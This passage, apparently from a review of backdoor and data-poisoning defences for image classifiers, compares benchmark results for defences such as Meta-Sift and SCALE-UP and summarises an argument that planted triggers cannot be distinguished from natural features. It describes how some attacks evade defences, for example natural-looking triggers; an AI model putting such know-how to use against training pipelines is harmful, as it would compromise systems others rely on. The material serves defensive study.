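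| SCALE-UP, ImageNet-1K | 78.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 99.7% | 20.2% |

Without a defence, the attacks had an average success rate of about 74% on both datasets. Average accuracy without poison or a defence was about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

On ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift was the only one of the 16 defences that stopped the attacks and kept the network accurate. This result covers three attacks, which all change the labels of the poisoned images. The other two attacks, including Narcissus, did not work on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so the result does not show whether Meta-Sift stops attacks that use correctly labelled poison.

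On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift left the network with only 12.6% accuracy even without any poison. Abad and colleagues discuss the loss of accuracy in connection with harder triggers such as Narcissus, against which accuracy fell below 10%, but triggers can't be the main cause if accuracy was already so low without them. The selected subset may have been too small to train a classifier with 100 classes. If so, the low accuracy would matter less to a trainer who wanted the subset only for a filter.

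The attack success rates on CIFAR-100 are more worrying for such a trainer, rising from 0.4% without poison to 68.3% when 20% of the data was poisoned. A network trained only on clean images should not respond to the trigger so often, which suggests that Meta-Sift's selection contained poison. That would conflict with the 100% precision Zeng and colleagues reported. However, Abad and colleagues used the default settings for every defence and acknowledge that this probably made several of them look worse than they could be.

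SCALE-UP's results are harder to interpret. Abad and colleagues say that it left the backdoor active on the samples it did not filter out. If they calculated the success rate only for inputs that passed the filter, the rate could be high even if the filter rejected many others. The accuracy figures are clearer evidence of a problem. If rejected inputs counted as errors, SCALE-UP must have rejected many legitimate photographs, especially on ImageNet-1K, where accuracy was about 49 percentage points lower than without a defence. Defenders run this risk when they use a threshold they have not checked on clean data from the same task.

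Individual results also varied by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 attack ten times, its success rate varied considerably against more than half of the defences.

### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

All of these methods assume something about the trigger or the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that such assumptions are unavoidable because, without them, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

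The argument starts from robust statistics, the study of how to learn from partly corrupted data. The field's guarantees depend on knowing something about the clean data, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs, so a defender can't calculate which pictures don't belong.

Two examples support the argument. The first added computer-generated hats to some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained network then tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when they contained a hat. The poisoned images were fairly realistic and their labels were correct. The second example left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of another object could make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", so an attacker can use the ball exactly like a planted trigger.

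The hats show why better statistics would not solve the problem. Imagine two datasets that are identical down to the last pixel. In one, an attacker added the hats, and in the other, some owners really did put hats on their cats. A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer for both. If it flags the attack, it also gives a false alarm on the honest dataset. Across many such pairs,

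detection rate = false positive rate

which is no better than guessing.

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Activation clustering needs poisoned and clean samples to have separate activations. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for a contributor to prevent this separation, since a contributor doesn't control how the network trains, but Khaddaj and colleagues cite later attacks that succeed by making the activations overlap. Neural Cleanse needs the trigger to be smaller than, for example, a hat. Incompatibility clustering assumes that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but poisoned samples with correct labels can. Other methods guarantee that no small group of training samples can change a prediction. These guarantees also limit the useful things a network can learn from small groups, such as what a rare breed of dog looks like.

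They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average performance on samples with some feature when the training data contain k other samples with it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from one more sample. A trigger should be strong, because a few poisoned samples are enough to teach it to the network, whereas one more picture containing grass makes little difference. To measure this for a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation. It flags the samples with the strongest feature, and the trainer removes them.

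This assumption is attractive because an attacker can't easily get around it. If another feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender has at least as much reason to worry about it. But the detector will also flag a strong natural feature in a clean dataset, so the trainer may discard useful data.

The argument rules out a detector that works on any dataset against any trigger without further information, but not detectors that work against particular kinds of attack. Stickers, single pixels and false labels are not natural features of road signs, so a defender who expects such attacks can reasonably look for them. Switching to hats also has drawbacks for the attacker, because the trigger has to look natural in the training data and may work less reliably.

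Information from outside the dataset can also separate the two cases. Provenance records might show that one account uploaded all the cats in hats. Honest contractors can repeat the training job, which provides a comparison that the suspect network's maker does not control. A trusted dataset also provides such a comparison. If 1% of the cats in the training data wear hats, finding no hats in about 300 cat photographs from an independent source would be good evidence that the hats are not natural. The defender would still have to think of checking for hats.

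Even a perfect trusted dataset would not reveal the tennis ball as a trigger, because tennis balls are legitimate content. An input filter could stop the attack only by rejecting pictures that contain one, including harmless pictures of tennis balls. The defender may do better to change the network so that a small object no longer overrides the rest of the picture. This repair doesn't require knowing whether an attacker caused the flaw.
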